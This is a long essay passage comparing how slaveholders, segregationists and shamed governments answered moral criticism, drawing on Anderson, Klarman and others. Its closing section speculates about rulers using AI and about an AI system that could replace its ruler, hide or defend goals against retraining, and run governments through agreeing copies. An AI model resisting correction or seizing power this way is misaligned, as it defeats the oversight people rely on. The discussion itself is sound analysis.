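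Brazilian slaveholders mostly kept defending slavery as a necessary evil. They tended to say that it was a bad inheritance from the Portuguese, that civilized opinion was against it, and that ending it quickly would ruin agriculture. Few claimed, as Calhoun had, that it was the best foundation for free institutions. One likely reason is that Brazil had a large free Black and mixed-race population, some of whom owned slaves, so slaveholders had less use for a theory that every Black person belonged in slavery.

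In 1871 the government of Brazil's Emperor Pedro II passed a law over the objections of many coffee planters. It freed children born to enslaved women from then on, but let the mothers' owners keep the children working until they were twenty-one. The law resembled Randolph's plan for Virginia, except that it did not require those it freed to leave the country.

Brazil's planters made modest claims for slavery, but they were slow to give it up. Brazil abolished slavery in May 1888, twenty-three years after the United States and later than any other country in the Americas. By then only about 700,000 people remained in slavery, large numbers were walking off the plantations of São Paulo, and planters there were hiring Italian immigrants. *American Mirror*, a dissertation on Brazil and the United States, describes a "smooth transition from slave to free labor" that American capital and expertise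 helped along, and it was smooth compared with a civil war. But Brazil's late abolition shows that people who admit a practice is wrong and keep asking for more time can hold on to it even longer than people who call it a blessing.

### White Southerners after *Brown*

In May 1954 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race. White Southerners no longer had slaves to lose, but segregation gave them better schools and higher status, and the voting rules that accompanied it kept most Black Southerners from the polls.

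Segregation had begun to weaken in places before the ruling. Black voter registration in the Deep South had increased tenfold in the decade after the Second World War. Some cities there had hired Black police officers and seated Black jurors for the first time in generations. James Folsom won the governorship of Alabama by talking about economics and playing down race.

The legal historian Michael Klarman argues that *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, set back racial progress in the South. In *How Brown Changed Race Relations* (1994), he called this the backlash thesis. In a later essay, he writes that the ruling's more immediate effect was to "crystallize the resistance of southern whites," make Southern politics more radical and create a climate for violence. In 1956, about a hundred Southern members of Congress signed a manifesto against the decision.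 Virginia closed some public schools rather than integrate them. Ten years after the ruling, only about one Black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

Klarman also thinks the backlash helped produce the civil rights laws. White voters rewarded the most defiant politicians, some of whom met peaceful protest with violence. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, police commissioner Eugene "Bull" Connor turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children, and Northerners watched it on television. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Wendell Phillips had defended the abolitionists' effect on the South in much the same way.

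According to the University of Virginia School of Law, Klarman believes *Brown* could not have happened without a civil rights movement that was already under way. He also credits enforcement for meaningful desegregation. According to History News Network, he dates it to the years when the Johnson administration enforced the 1964 Civil Rights Act and threatened to cut off money to school districts that refused to integrate.

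The historian David Garrow blamed the resistance on the Court's timidity. In its second *Brown* decision, in 1955, the Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed" and set no deadline, which Garrow thought emboldened the resisters. Mark Tushnet, a legal scholar, objected that Klarman undervalued *Brown* as a statement of constitutional principle with large effects outside Southern schools. He also thought Klarman made the later changes look inevitable.

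A firm deadline should have made the backlash worse if Klarman is right that the threat of integration caused it, whereas it should have weakened the backlash if Garrow is right that the Court's hesitation was the cause. Many Southern districts did give in after 1964, once refusing could cost them federal money, which supports Garrow's view. But they gave in to a Congress and a president backed by Northern opinion, which the Court had lacked in 1955. Klarman argues that the backlash had helped to change that opinion.

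The first half of the thesis has a problem with dates, much as Webster's did. In 1948, six years before *Brown*, Southern Democrats who objected to President Truman's civil rights program ran their own presidential candidate, Strom Thurmond, who carried four Deep South states. White Southerners were already organizing resistance when the Court ruled, and *Brown* probably spread it to states and politicians that had been more relaxed. *Brown* was also a court order, so it can't show how white Southerners would have responded to moral criticism alone. They hardened when an authority told them to stop, as Virginia's slaveholders had when their own legislature considered a plan of emancipation.

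### Governments shamed from abroad

Governments now regularly condemn other governments over human rights, and so do organizations such as Amnesty International. Political scientists call this naming and shaming. One hope is that citizens who hear the criticism will press their own government to change. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which citizens hear it.

Survey experiments on foreign criticism of governments have produced conflicting results. In some, people who learned of the criticism disapproved more of their government's behavior and wanted reform. In others, in countries from China to Israel, they became more supportive of the government or the criticized policy. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) reviews both groups of studies. Scholars including Jack Snyder and Rochelle Terman attribute the increased support to national attachment, because people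 who see their nationality as a large part of who they are feel personally attacked when their country is criticized. Terman has also found that some leaders cited foreign criticism when they ran for reelection.

*Whose critique matters* (Abramson, Menon and Gitlin, 2025), one of the Israeli experiments, tested the effect of varying who was speaking. It surveyed Jewish Israelis in the fall of 2021. Murray (2024), in *A study examined reactions of Jewish Israelis to human rights criticism*, reports that there were more than 2,000 participants. Some read a statement that Israel was responsible for the Palestinians' dismal condition and had to change it. The speaker was an Israeli, a Jewish American or another American. A comparison group read no criticism.

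Participants who read the statement from an American, Jewish or not, became less supportive of improving the treatment of Palestinians than the comparison group, while those who read it from an Israeli did not. Participants thought Jewish Americans had better intentions than other Americans, but this did not prevent the backlash. Earlier experiments on outside critics mostly measured how people rated the critic or the message. In this one, criticism moved opinion on the issue itself further from the critics' position than no criticism did, which is better evidence of hardening than any of the experiments on blaming meat eaters provide. The researchers still advised human rights groups not to give up shaming altogether, but to rely more on credible critics inside the country.

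People in these experiments read whatever the researcher gives them, but outside the laboratory they can choose not to. Gruffydd-Jones tested whether this matters with 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021. He first asked which of three articles they would like to read: one on American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, one on the vaccination of foreign students in Guangzhou, or one on the declining appeal of monster movies. He then randomly gave each person either the American criticism or the monster movie article, regardless of their choice.

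Just over a third of them, 397 people, had wanted to read the criticism. About 62 percent of those who chose it had above-average nationalism, compared with 74 percent of the rest. Gruffydd-Jones had predicted the opposite, that strong nationalists would seek out the criticism to get angry at it.

The criticism had no significant effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8, and made them 5.2 points more likely to call China democratic. It hardly changed their opinion of the government's handling of COVID-19, probably because they had already made up their minds after living with the policy for a year. Oddly, it also made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the outbreak. They may have expected an inquiry to clear their country's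 name.

The shifts were small, and Gruffydd-Jones measured them right after people read the article. His participants were younger, more urban and better educated than most Chinese people. Even the comparison group had seen the critical headline, which might hide part of the effect. But if he is right, earlier experiments exaggerate how often foreign criticism backfires in ordinary life, because most people who would resent it never read it. A government that wants a backlash has to spread the criticism itself, as Chinese state media often did during the pandemic.

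The abolitionists' mailings of 1835 also went to people who had not asked for them. The Chinese experiment suggests that unwilling readers are the most likely to rally around their own side, although Rabin's argument about moral constraints gave some reason to think that mailing them would help. Southern leaders burned the tracts and then made speeches about the insult, so few white Southerners read the arguments but nearly all of them knew of the attack.

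Other experiments found that shaming had no effect. In *Catching flies with vinegar or honey*, participants considered whether their country should join a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise from other countries raised support for joining, but shaming did not.

Shaming has worked more reliably on third parties. *Race, shaming, and international human rights* (American Journal of Political Science, 2024) describes two experiments with more than 6,700 Americans, which found that people who read human rights reports criticizing Israel or China thought less well of those countries. *Champions and pariahs* describes another American experiment, in which one country's criticism of another damaged the target's reputation, improved the critic's, and slightly strengthened support for the principle at issue. But *Does defiance work* (2026) reports that when a shamed government is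 defiant, foreigners may become less willing to support the people pressing claims against it, even if they think no better of the government. A campaign that fails with its target may still win over outsiders, but only if they stay interested in the victims after the target has responded.

### Comparing the cases

| Ruling group | Stake | Main critics | Public doctrine | Enforcement | Who could decide |
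|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American slaveholders, to 1861 | Slave property, safety, status | Northern abolitionists | Hardened into praise | Hardened | Their own state legislatures |
| British West Indian planters, to 1833 | Slave property, safety | British abolitionists | Softened in Parliament after 1807 | Hardened in Jamaica after the revolt | Parliament |
| Russian serf owners, to 1861 | Labor and income | Reformers, including officials and nobles | Remained weak | No comparable crackdown | The tsar |
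| Brazilian slaveholders, to 1888 | Slave property | Britain, then Brazilian abolitionists | Mostly necessary evil | Loosened from 1871 | Parliament and the emperor |
| White Southerners after 1954 | Status, schools, political power | Black Southerners, federal courts | Hardened | Hardened for about a decade | Congress and the president |
| Governments shamed from abroad | Varies | Foreign states and organizations | Public support rose in some experiments | Not tested | Usually the government itself |

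How much a ruling group stood to lose is a poor guide to whether its beliefs hardened in these cases. Russian nobles stood to lose control of more than twenty million people, yet they wrote hardly any pamphlets defending it. Having a lot to lose may be necessary for a group's beliefs to harden, since few people build a doctrine around something they could easily give up, but it is clearly not sufficient.

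Differences in audience explain these cases better. The slaveholders of the American South spoke largely to one another and to white voters who shared their fears, and these audiences applauded praise for slavery. The West India interest had to win over British politicians who owned no slaves, and it came to ask for time and money. Russian nobles had to please a tsar who already disliked serfdom. In the worked example of the rulers and their peers, people without a stake could keep the group's beliefs from drifting toward approval. These cases fit that idea, but they fit a simpler one equally well, that defenders of bondage say whatever their listeners will accept, regardless of what they themselves believe.

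Outsiders or superiors were mainly responsible for ending these systems. Parliament overruled the planters, the tsar overruled his nobles, and Congress overruled the segregationists. The Constitution left slavery to the slave states, so nobody could overrule them peacefully, and it took a war to free their slaves. Brazil is harder to classify, since planters had great influence in its parliament, but the emperor could choose ministers who would act against them. In all these cases the decision makers also had practical reasons to act. British ministers feared another Jamaican revolt, Alexander feared a rising from below, and Brazil's planters could see their workers leaving. Moral criticism may have convinced the decision makers that these systems were wrong, but fear seems to have strongly influenced when they acted.

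Five historical cases are too few to test these patterns properly, and they are not independent of one another. Britain abolished slavery in its colonies and then pressed Brazil to stop importing slaves. Calhoun used the West Indies as a warning, and Larry Tise traced many American proslavery arguments to British defenders of West Indian slavery. Many segregationists in 1954 were descended from people who had defended slavery in 1854. The verdict also depends on which cases are compared, a point *Slavery and Economic Development* makes about history in general when it compares Brazil with the South. Brazilian planters look flexible next to South Carolina's, but most of the Spanish American republics had abolished slavery decades before Brazil did.

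These cases are also famous because the ruling groups resisted. Historians have little to argue about when a ruling group gives way early, and few people outside the field know how New York's slaveholders lost their slaves after 1799. Groups that nobody criticized are missing too, since they had no reason to write a defense. In a fair sample, which would include both kinds of group, defiance would probably be a less common response to criticism than these cases suggest.

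## Why moral argument failed with slaveholders, and whom it moved

A moral argument can end an oppressive practice by persuading either the people who profit from it or others with the power to stop them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks it rarely persuades those who profit, because holding power over people distorts one's judgment about how to treat them.

Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* explains Anderson's reasoning in detail. Drawing on John Dewey, Anderson argues that people who can enforce their demands and answer to nobody find it very hard to distinguish what they want from what is right. Customers complain to a shopkeeper who overcharges, but a planter could whip anyone on his land who complained. When his wishes conflicted with his morals, he distorted the facts or the principle until the duty no longer applied to him, often without noticing.

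In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson examined the arguments that white abolitionists used against American slaveholders. The abolitionists relied on the standard methods of moral philosophy, which Anderson concluded did little to correct slaveholders' judgment.

### How slaveholders answered each method

Abolitionists often appealed to abstract principles such as equal human rights. William Harper, whose essay appears in Teaching American History's *Slavery in Light of Social Ethics*, admitted "the existence of a moral law, binding on societies as on individuals," even while he attacked natural rights. James Henley Thornwell, in *A Southern Christian View of Slavery*, an address that the Southern Presbyterian church adopted in December 1861, called human rights "not a fixed, but a fluctuating quantity." In his view, people had the rights they were fit to exercise, and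 critics had to show that slaves were fit for more than they had. That was hard to show in South Carolina, where teaching a slave to read was a crime. (Thornwell himself wanted to repeal such laws.)

Thornwell accepted the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, but argued that slavery was an exception. He pointed out that Old Testament law forbids a man to marry his brother's wife and then commands it in one case. In the same way, he said, the Bible commands love but expressly permits slavery. Abolitionists could reply that the Bible can permit something without approving of it, since Jesus said Moses had allowed divorce only because people's hearts were hard.

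Thornwell also had a better argument. He said the Golden Rule requires us to give others what it would be reasonable to demand in their place, which may differ from what they want. A judge would not want to go to prison, but he may still sentence a thief. The rule therefore condemns slavery only if a slave's demand for freedom is reasonable, and that was the point in dispute. Thornwell was right that the rule can't settle this alone, but a slave, unlike a thief, has done nothing to deserve being denied freedom.

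Other critics asked slaveholders to imagine trading places. In a private note of about 1854, Abraham Lincoln reasoned that if a man may enslave others because he is cleverer, he must become the slave of the first person he meets who is cleverer than he is. A slaveholder could answer that race determined who could be enslaved, and that his own race could not be. He could also imagine being a slave and find it pleasant, because he believed slaves were contented. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson suggests that what people chose to do is a better test. Slaves kept escaping to the North, but free workers did not go south in large numbers to ask for masters.

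Philosophers also test principles against their judgments about particular cases and adjust both until the two are consistent, a method that John Rawls later called reflective equilibrium. The result depends on where a person starts. A planter who believed that God had blessed slaveholding patriarchs and that Black people could not govern themselves could make his beliefs consistent by continuing to approve of slavery. Many white abolitionists shared some of these beliefs, which made the beliefs hard to challenge. When critics appealed to the intuition that slavery is wrong, Thornwell replied that prejudices feel just as certain as truths. He would trust only intuitions that mature minds everywhere shared. He said that most of mankind had approved of slavery, and he cited philosophers, statesmen and lawmakers but no slaves as evidence.

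Thornwell's answers show how a slaveholder could accept a principle and deny that it applied to him, but they don't prove that power was the reason. Anderson's evidence for bias includes the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women immediately but thought most slaves should wait decades. He imagined that slaves freed at once would take revenge and wreck the colonies. But Condorcet had no plantations of his own to protect, so his case is better evidence for the influence of racial prejudice and distance from the victims than for the influence of profit.

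Anderson has more trouble explaining Jefferson and Washington, who thought slavery was wrong even though they had nearly unlimited power over their slaves. She could reply that Jefferson distorted the facts instead, by predicting a war of extermination if freed people stayed in Virginia. That is partly convincing, since no such war followed emancipation in 1865, but the revolution in Saint-Domingue later gave him a real reason to fear one. In Jefferson's generation, moral argument often persuaded slaveholders that slavery was wrong without changing how they acted.

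### Contention and practical trials

Anderson's main remedy is contention, in which people at the bottom resist the rules, demand new ones and disrupt business as usual. Slaves did this when they walked off without a pass, broke tools, or killed and roasted the master's pig. Their resistance showed that they did not accept slavery and was harder to ignore than a pamphlet. Black abolitionists also demanded freedom and full legal rights, correcting their white allies, who tended to treat slavery as a problem of cruelty that called for pity.

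Public protest can also reveal hidden dissent, according to *A Epistemologia da Justiça* (2024), a Portuguese translation of Anderson's 2020 article on the epistemology of justice. People who privately reject a regime may obey because they think everyone else supports it. When enough of them protest, others learn that they are not alone and join in. Calhoun's South tried hard to keep dissenters from learning that others shared their views.

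Her second remedy is the practical trial, or "experiment in living." Harper had claimed that only force could train people to work steadily, and emancipation tested this claim. But white observers, including abolitionists, judged the results by the wrong standard. They called freed people lazy for growing their own food and refusing to work long hours on plantations. Tam explains Anderson's view that freed people were choosing as free people reasonably would, by recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines such trials in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She concludes that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists would have given them on principle, and that they partly corrected others' racist beliefs about them.

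Contention did much less to correct slaveholders. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in New Orleans, invented a disease, "drapetomania," to explain why slaves ran away. Virginia's legislators eventually responded to Nat Turner's revolt with tighter laws. Anderson's own example from the civil rights movement has a similar problem, because the protesters influenced Southern segregationists largely through other people. She says that the segregationists were happy to talk indefinitely, and that protesters made progress when Northerners saw the violence on television and Northern firms began to worry about their Southern stores.

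Anderson seems aware of the difficulty, observing in *Can We Talk?* (2022) that people who hear a concern as an attack on their group resist the facts to avoid shame and blame. People are very likely to hear disruption of their own lives as an attack.

### Britain, and groups that cannot protest

Anderson's 2015 paper draws a general lesson from one country. She discusses the British case in other work, and Tam has since criticized her on it, pointing out that enslaved people in the colonies took little direct part in the British campaign of 1787–1807 against the slave trade. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote and campaigned, but they were a small minority of the movement.

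Tam also thinks most Britons already knew slavery was wrong. They tolerated it because they took pride in British commerce and expected one another to support it. Abolitionists changed this by speaking as patriots and appealing to pride in British liberty. They could cite Lord Mansfield, who ruled in 1772 that a master could not forcibly ship James Somerset, an enslaved man, out of England. Many people took the ruling to mean that slavery was foreign to English law.

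This fits the record in Parliament, where the planters' allies soon stopped praising slavery. But Tam's account ends in 1807, before the Jamaican revolt, a case of large-scale contention that came shortly before Parliament abolished slavery itself. The second British campaign is therefore a good example for Anderson, though the first is a poor one.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, raise a problem for Tam's explanation too. To show that reasoning changed British opinion, a historian would need evidence that the people who heard the arguments were the same people who changed their minds, that they heard the arguments first, and that nothing else caused both, but nobody surveyed the petitioners. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the timing of the campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which could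 have made Britons more willing both to listen and to change their minds. Anderson's claims about contention need the same three kinds of evidence.

Anderson's view can't be the whole truth. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries later restricted child labor, mostly because adults argued on behalf of the victims. Animals, small children and future generations can't organize a protest, so they would have little hope if such arguments never worked. But people lost little by no longer beating cattle. Advocates have had far less success against factory farming, where producers and consumers have much more to lose.

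### Slaveholders who changed their minds

Some slaveholders did act on principle. In 1791 Robert Carter, one of the richest planters in Virginia, began to free more than 450 people. He had undergone a religious conversion and wrote in the deed that keeping them enslaved was "contrary to the true Principles of Religion and Justice."

Edward Coles came to the same conclusion as a student at the College of William and Mary, where Dew later taught. His professor lectured on the rights of man and could not justify slavery when Coles asked him to. Coles decided never to hold slaves, but hid this from his father and revealed it only after he had inherited some. In 1814 he asked Jefferson to lead a campaign for emancipation, and Jefferson declined. Coles took his slaves to Illinois in 1819, freed them on the way and helped them get land. As governor, he helped defeat a plan to legalize slavery there.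 Abstract principle persuaded Coles, perhaps because he accepted it before he owned any slaves.

Quakers persuaded one another over decades. The New Jersey preacher John Woolman visited Quaker slaveholders at home and reasoned with them. By 1776 the Philadelphia meeting was ready to expel members who refused to free their slaves. By then Quaker slaveholders risked their standing among their peers by keeping slaves, while South Carolina planters faced that risk for freeing them.

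Argument could persuade slaveholders even in the 1830s. Theodore Weld talked with James Birney in Alabama before Birney became an abolitionist. William Brisbane of South Carolina set out to refute an antislavery argument and found he couldn't. He sold his slaves, moved north, and later bought many of them back to free them.

These cases fit Kumar and May's view in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*. They think reasoning works over time among people who trust each other, though they concede that people can stretch an open-ended principle to excuse what they already want to do. They cite Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals, after long exchanges with friends she had made on Twitter. They also cite an experiment in which students who studied an argument against factory-farmed meat bought slightly fewer meat meals over the following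 weeks. Coles trusted his professor and Woolman's hosts shared his faith, but few planters had any such relationship with Garrison.

Converts were still rare. In 1810, after the wave of manumissions that followed the Revolution, Virginia had about thirteen enslaved people for every free Black person. Converts are also easier to find in the historical record than slaveholders who heard the same arguments from a friend and did nothing.

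### A rival account: security and threat

*The Evolution of Moral Progress*, by Allen Buchanan and Powell, puts less weight on power. It calls inclusive morality, which extends moral concern to outsiders, a "luxury good" that becomes common and stable only when life is fairly safe. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, explain that people become more hostile to outsiders when conditions are harsh, or when they merely believe they are. Leaders can therefore reverse moral progress by spreading false alarms.

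This explains some things about the South that Anderson's theory does not. Slaveholders had as much power over their slaves in 1785 as in 1855, but by 1855 they had heard thirty years of warnings about Northern enemies and slave revolts. However, the 1850s were very prosperous for cotton planters, and Turner's revolt, a real threat, at first led Virginians to discuss freeing slaves. Buchanan and Powell can answer that fear matters more than wealth, but a historian would then need to measure the fear separately, or the theory could explain any outcome.

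The two theories also recommend different things. Anderson wants the oppressed to disrupt the lives of the powerful. If Buchanan and Powell are right, disruption frightens the powerful and makes them less willing to include anyone. Both could be right if disruption hardens the people it threatens but persuades people who feel safe, such as the many Northerners who had no reason to fear a slave revolt.

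Some critics doubted that anyone can identify moral progress without first assuming a moral theory, an objection Buchanan and Powell (2019) discuss in *Reply to Comments*. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes instead to judge a change by the process that produced it. The South's new doctrine does badly by that standard, because its defenders developed it while postmasters withheld abolitionist mail and courts refused to hear Black witnesses against white people.

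### The audience in the North

In a July 1852 speech in Rochester, New York, the formerly enslaved writer Frederick Douglass refused to argue that a slave is a human being. He said Virginia punished 72 crimes with death if a Black man committed them and only two if a white man did, so its lawmakers already treated slaves as responsible people. He called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument." Philip Yaure's *Deliberation and Emancipation* draws on Douglass and his fellow abolitionist Martin Delany to argue that being reasonable toward an oppressive ideology can help sustain it. Calhoun had refused to debate abolitionists for much the same reason. Douglass was speaking to Northerners and trying to shame them into acting.

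Northern support grew quickly in the 1830s. In 1837–38 the American Anti-Slavery Society counted more than 400,000 signatures on antislavery petitions, probably four to six times as many as in the first session of the campaign. The largest group of signatures was on petitions against annexing Texas, which many people who weren't abolitionists also opposed. Estimates of the society's membership around 1840 range from 150,000 to 250,000, or roughly 2 percent of people in the free states.

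Attempts to silence abolitionists won them some of their most useful allies. Gerrit Smith, a rich New York landowner, joined them after a mob broke up their meeting in Utica in 1835. Salmon Chase, a Cincinnati lawyer who later became Lincoln's treasury secretary, took up the cause after a mob wrecked James Birney's abolitionist press in 1836. Both mobs were Northern, though many of the rioters wanted to protect trade with the South. Southern congressmen also drew people to the abolitionists' side with the gag rules, which many Northerners who cared little about slaves saw as a threat to their own right to petition.

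Presidential elections show how far the change went.

| Year | Antislavery candidate | Votes | National share | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Birney, Liberty | 7,000 | 0.3% | End federal support for slavery |
| 1844 | Birney, Liberty | 62,000 | 2.3% | Same |
| 1848 | Van Buren, Free Soil | 291,000 | 10% | No slavery in the territories |
| 1852 | Hale, Free Soil | 155,000 | 5% | Same |
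| 1856 | Frémont, Republican | 1.3 million | 33% | Same |
| 1860 | Lincoln, Republican | 1.9 million | 40% | Same |

The antislavery vote grew most after the antislavery parties began asking for less. Many Free Soilers wanted the territories for white farmers and had no interest in Black people's rights. The vote also halved between 1848 and 1852, even though abolitionists kept talking. The biggest jump followed the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854. Southern senators had insisted that the act open land to slavery where Congress had banned it since 1820. The Whig party also collapsed in those years, which left many Northern voters looking for a new party.

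Harsher enforcement of fugitive slave laws moved people who had ignored the abolitionists. In 1854 federal troops marched Anthony Burns, who had escaped from Virginia, through Boston to a ship that returned him to slavery. Amos Lawrence, a conservative textile merchant, wrote that he and his friends had gone to bed as compromising Whigs and "waked up stark mad Abolitionists."

Northern institutions made such changes of mind easier. Julia Hermann argues in *The dynamics of moral progress* that beliefs and institutions change together, and New York is a good example. The last slaves there became free in 1827, so by the time Garrison's followers arrived, New Yorkers had no slaveholding of their own to defend.

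### Success elsewhere, and its cost

Antislavery argument hardened some Northerners as well. Rioters in New York attacked Black homes and churches in 1834. A Philadelphia mob burned the abolitionists' new meeting hall in 1838, three days after it opened, and Pennsylvania took the vote away from Black men the same year.

Winning over a few bystanders could also backfire. In 1844 Birney took nearly 16,000 votes in New York, which James Polk won by about 5,000. If a third of Birney's voters there had chosen Henry Clay and the rest had stayed home, Clay would have become president. Polk wanted to annex Texas, and Congress voted to do so, as a slave state, a few months after he won.

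Most Northerners were still not abolitionists in 1861. That March, after seven states had seceded, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have protected slavery in the states forever, and Lincoln said he did not object. But slaveholders had come to see a ban on slavery in the territories as an attack on slavery itself, and they rejected the offer and started a war that ended slavery. If they had accepted, they could probably have kept slavery for many more years.

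The hardening of slaveholders' beliefs thus helped abolitionists succeed in the North, much as Wendell Phillips had hoped. It helped because Northern voters had little stake in slavery, slaveholders' demands reached into Northern towns, and the North could eventually overrule the South by force. Critics without such an audience may only harden the ruling group's beliefs.

Phillips, who was white and lived in Boston, suffered few of the consequences. Enslaved and free Black Southerners lived under harsher laws for a generation, and in 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave the state or be enslaved. Around 700,000 soldiers died in the Civil War, which freed about four million people. Gentler critics might have avoided some of this suffering, but only by persuading Southern states to end slavery themselves, which none had yet done, and millions would have remained enslaved in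 the meantime. Douglass, who had been enslaved, wanted more agitation.

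## Would an AI, or a ruler armed with AI, reform or rationalize?

The abolitionists could win without persuading slaveholders, because Northern voters had the power to overrule the South. Critics of a future ruler might succeed only by persuading the ruler, because advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over a country with far fewer helpers than past dictators needed. An AI system might eventually hold such power itself.

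A human ruler would have much the same mind as Calhoun or Alexander II, but better tools. An AI system might have a very different mind, so the history of slavery is a weaker guide to how it would behave.

### A human ruler who no longer needs people

Slaveholders needed their neighbors to ride in slave patrols and enslaved people to pick the cotton. Rulers often gave way when people began to withhold such labor, as Brazil's planters did when their workers walked off the plantations. A ruler whose AI systems could farm, keep accounts and fight would lose much less if his subjects stopped cooperating, because he would not need workers who might strike or soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Disruption from below, which Elizabeth Anderson considers the main remedy for the moral bias of the powerful, would be much less effective.

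Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that much past moral progress came about because wronged groups spoke up for themselves, but that if people one day create digital minds, they could design them never to complain about servitude and even to enjoy it. Thomas Dew insisted, against the evidence, that no merrier being existed than the American slave. A ruler who designed his own subjects could make such a claim true, and critics would then have to explain why their servitude was still wrong.

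Outside authorities would matter less too. The Forethought essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage. Members' moral beliefs followed the change in practice, and most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. Someone who used AI to dominate the world would face no such outside pressure, though someone who seized only one country would still face other governments.

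A dictator with AI would also hear less dissent from his own side. His ministers and generals can argue with him, resign or leak his plans. If he replaces them with AI systems, he can choose ones that agree with him. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect powerful people to do something like this, since politicians already pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it but rarely whether it is mistaken.

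The worked example of rulers under moral pressure shows how much advisers could matter. The outcome depends on *K*, the difficulty of self-deception. If *K* is 2, a ruler with no peers, a stake of 1 and moral pressure of 0.5 settles at an exploitation level of 0.57 and continues to believe that it is mostly wrong.

An AI adviser that writes a persuasive defense of anything he does could make it easier for him to deceive himself. If self-deception became four times easier, *K* would drop from 2 to 0.5, the same value as for planters who took most of their opinions from other planters. His exploitation would rise to 1, and he would no longer think he was doing anything wrong. An honest adviser could have the opposite effect. If honest advisers made self-deception twice as hard for those planters, their exploitation would fall from 1 to 0.67.

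These numbers are illustrations, but the point is realistic. Dew and Harper had to write their own defenses of slavery, and a planter who wanted an answer to a new objection had to wait for someone to publish one. A ruler with an AI system could generate a reply to any critic within seconds.

### Whether wealth or wisdom would reform him

AI might also make a ruler more willing to reform by reducing what he would lose by it. If machines do all the work, he doesn't need forced labor. The Forethought essay discusses a stronger version of this argument. People tire of spending on themselves sooner than they run out of good they could do for others. Someone millions of times richer than anyone today might therefore give away nearly everything, even if he cared about other people only slightly.

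Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force but doubt that it settles much. A ruler's selfish wants may have no natural limit, because he might want ever more shrines to himself or a bigger monument than his rival's. They also point to today's billionaires, whose combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn around $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence about someone vastly richer, but it gives little support to the hope that wealth makes people generous.

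Slaveholders also had more than money at stake. Jefferson said that white Southerners had the wolf by the ear, meaning that they could not safely free the people they enslaved. Someone who seized power by force would have good reason to fear the people he took it from in the same way. He might be willing to feed and house them lavishly and still refuse to let them vote.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that whether a dictator with superintelligent advisers would work out what is right and then do it depends on what he wants. A dictator who wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, would change course if a wise adviser showed him his mistake. But most people want particular things, such as their own power or the success of their religion, and would go on wanting them after hearing a good argument against them. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their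 drafts believed that a dictator with such advisers would do what is right.

The essay also poses a dilemma for those who think a ruler would reform if he learned the moral truth. If believing that something is wrong strongly motivates people to stop, a ruler who enjoys it has a reason not to find out, and if the belief doesn't motivate them, he can find out and carry on. Both happened under American slavery, when Southern postmasters kept antislavery tracts from readers who might have believed them, and Washington, who already agreed that slavery should end, kept his slaves until he died. If there is no objective moral truth, rulers who reflected carefully could still reach very different conclusions, so their subjects' fate would depend on which ruler they got.

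This is a good argument against relying on a dictator's conscience, but some powerful people do act on moral conclusions that cost them a great deal. Robert Carter, for example, freed more than 450 enslaved people in Virginia. But Carter was unusual, and a country with one ruler gets only one chance at finding someone like him. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more optimistic about a world in which power stays divided, because even a minority who care about doing good could then bargain with everyone else, whereas an absolute ruler doesn't need to bargain with anyone.

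The ruler would still depend on his AI systems. Developers could train them to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious soldier might, which would restore part of the check that human helpers used to provide. If developers instead trained them to obey him in everything, an AI system with goals of its own would have an opportunity to replace him, because he could hardly turn to other people to control it after using AI to overpower them.

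### Whether an AI would need excuses

A Virginian who called slavery despotism and lived off it felt uncomfortable only because he also wanted to think well of himself. An AI system may have no self-image to protect. It may also have bad but consistent values, which would let it dominate people without discomfort. In the worked example, such a ruler feels no moral pressure (*m* = 0) and exploits his subjects as much as he likes, whatever his critics say. He has no restraint left to lose, so their criticism can't harden him, and it can't reform him either.

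Rationalization is a slightly hopeful sign compared with indifference. A ruler who makes excuses still thinks he needs them, and critics can attack them. Calhoun's claim that slaves lived better than European paupers gave abolitionists something to disprove, which they would have lacked if he had simply not cared about the slaves.

An AI system might produce excuses anyway. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of self-serving arguments, so they can write a rationalization without feeling any need for one. Excuses may also be useful to an AI system. Developers can retrain it, whereas abolitionists could not retrain planters. But if a system had goals that retraining would remove, it would have a strategic reason to hide or defend them, much as Calhoun thought slaveholders should concede nothing.

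AI rulers could also be more uniform than human ones. Thousands of copies of one model might run a government together, and they would tend to agree because they had the same training. If each copy treated the others' agreement as independent evidence, the group would be more tightly clustered than any county of planters. It would have no dissenters like Birney or Grimké unless someone had deliberately trained a few copies differently.

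### Experiments on models that make excuses

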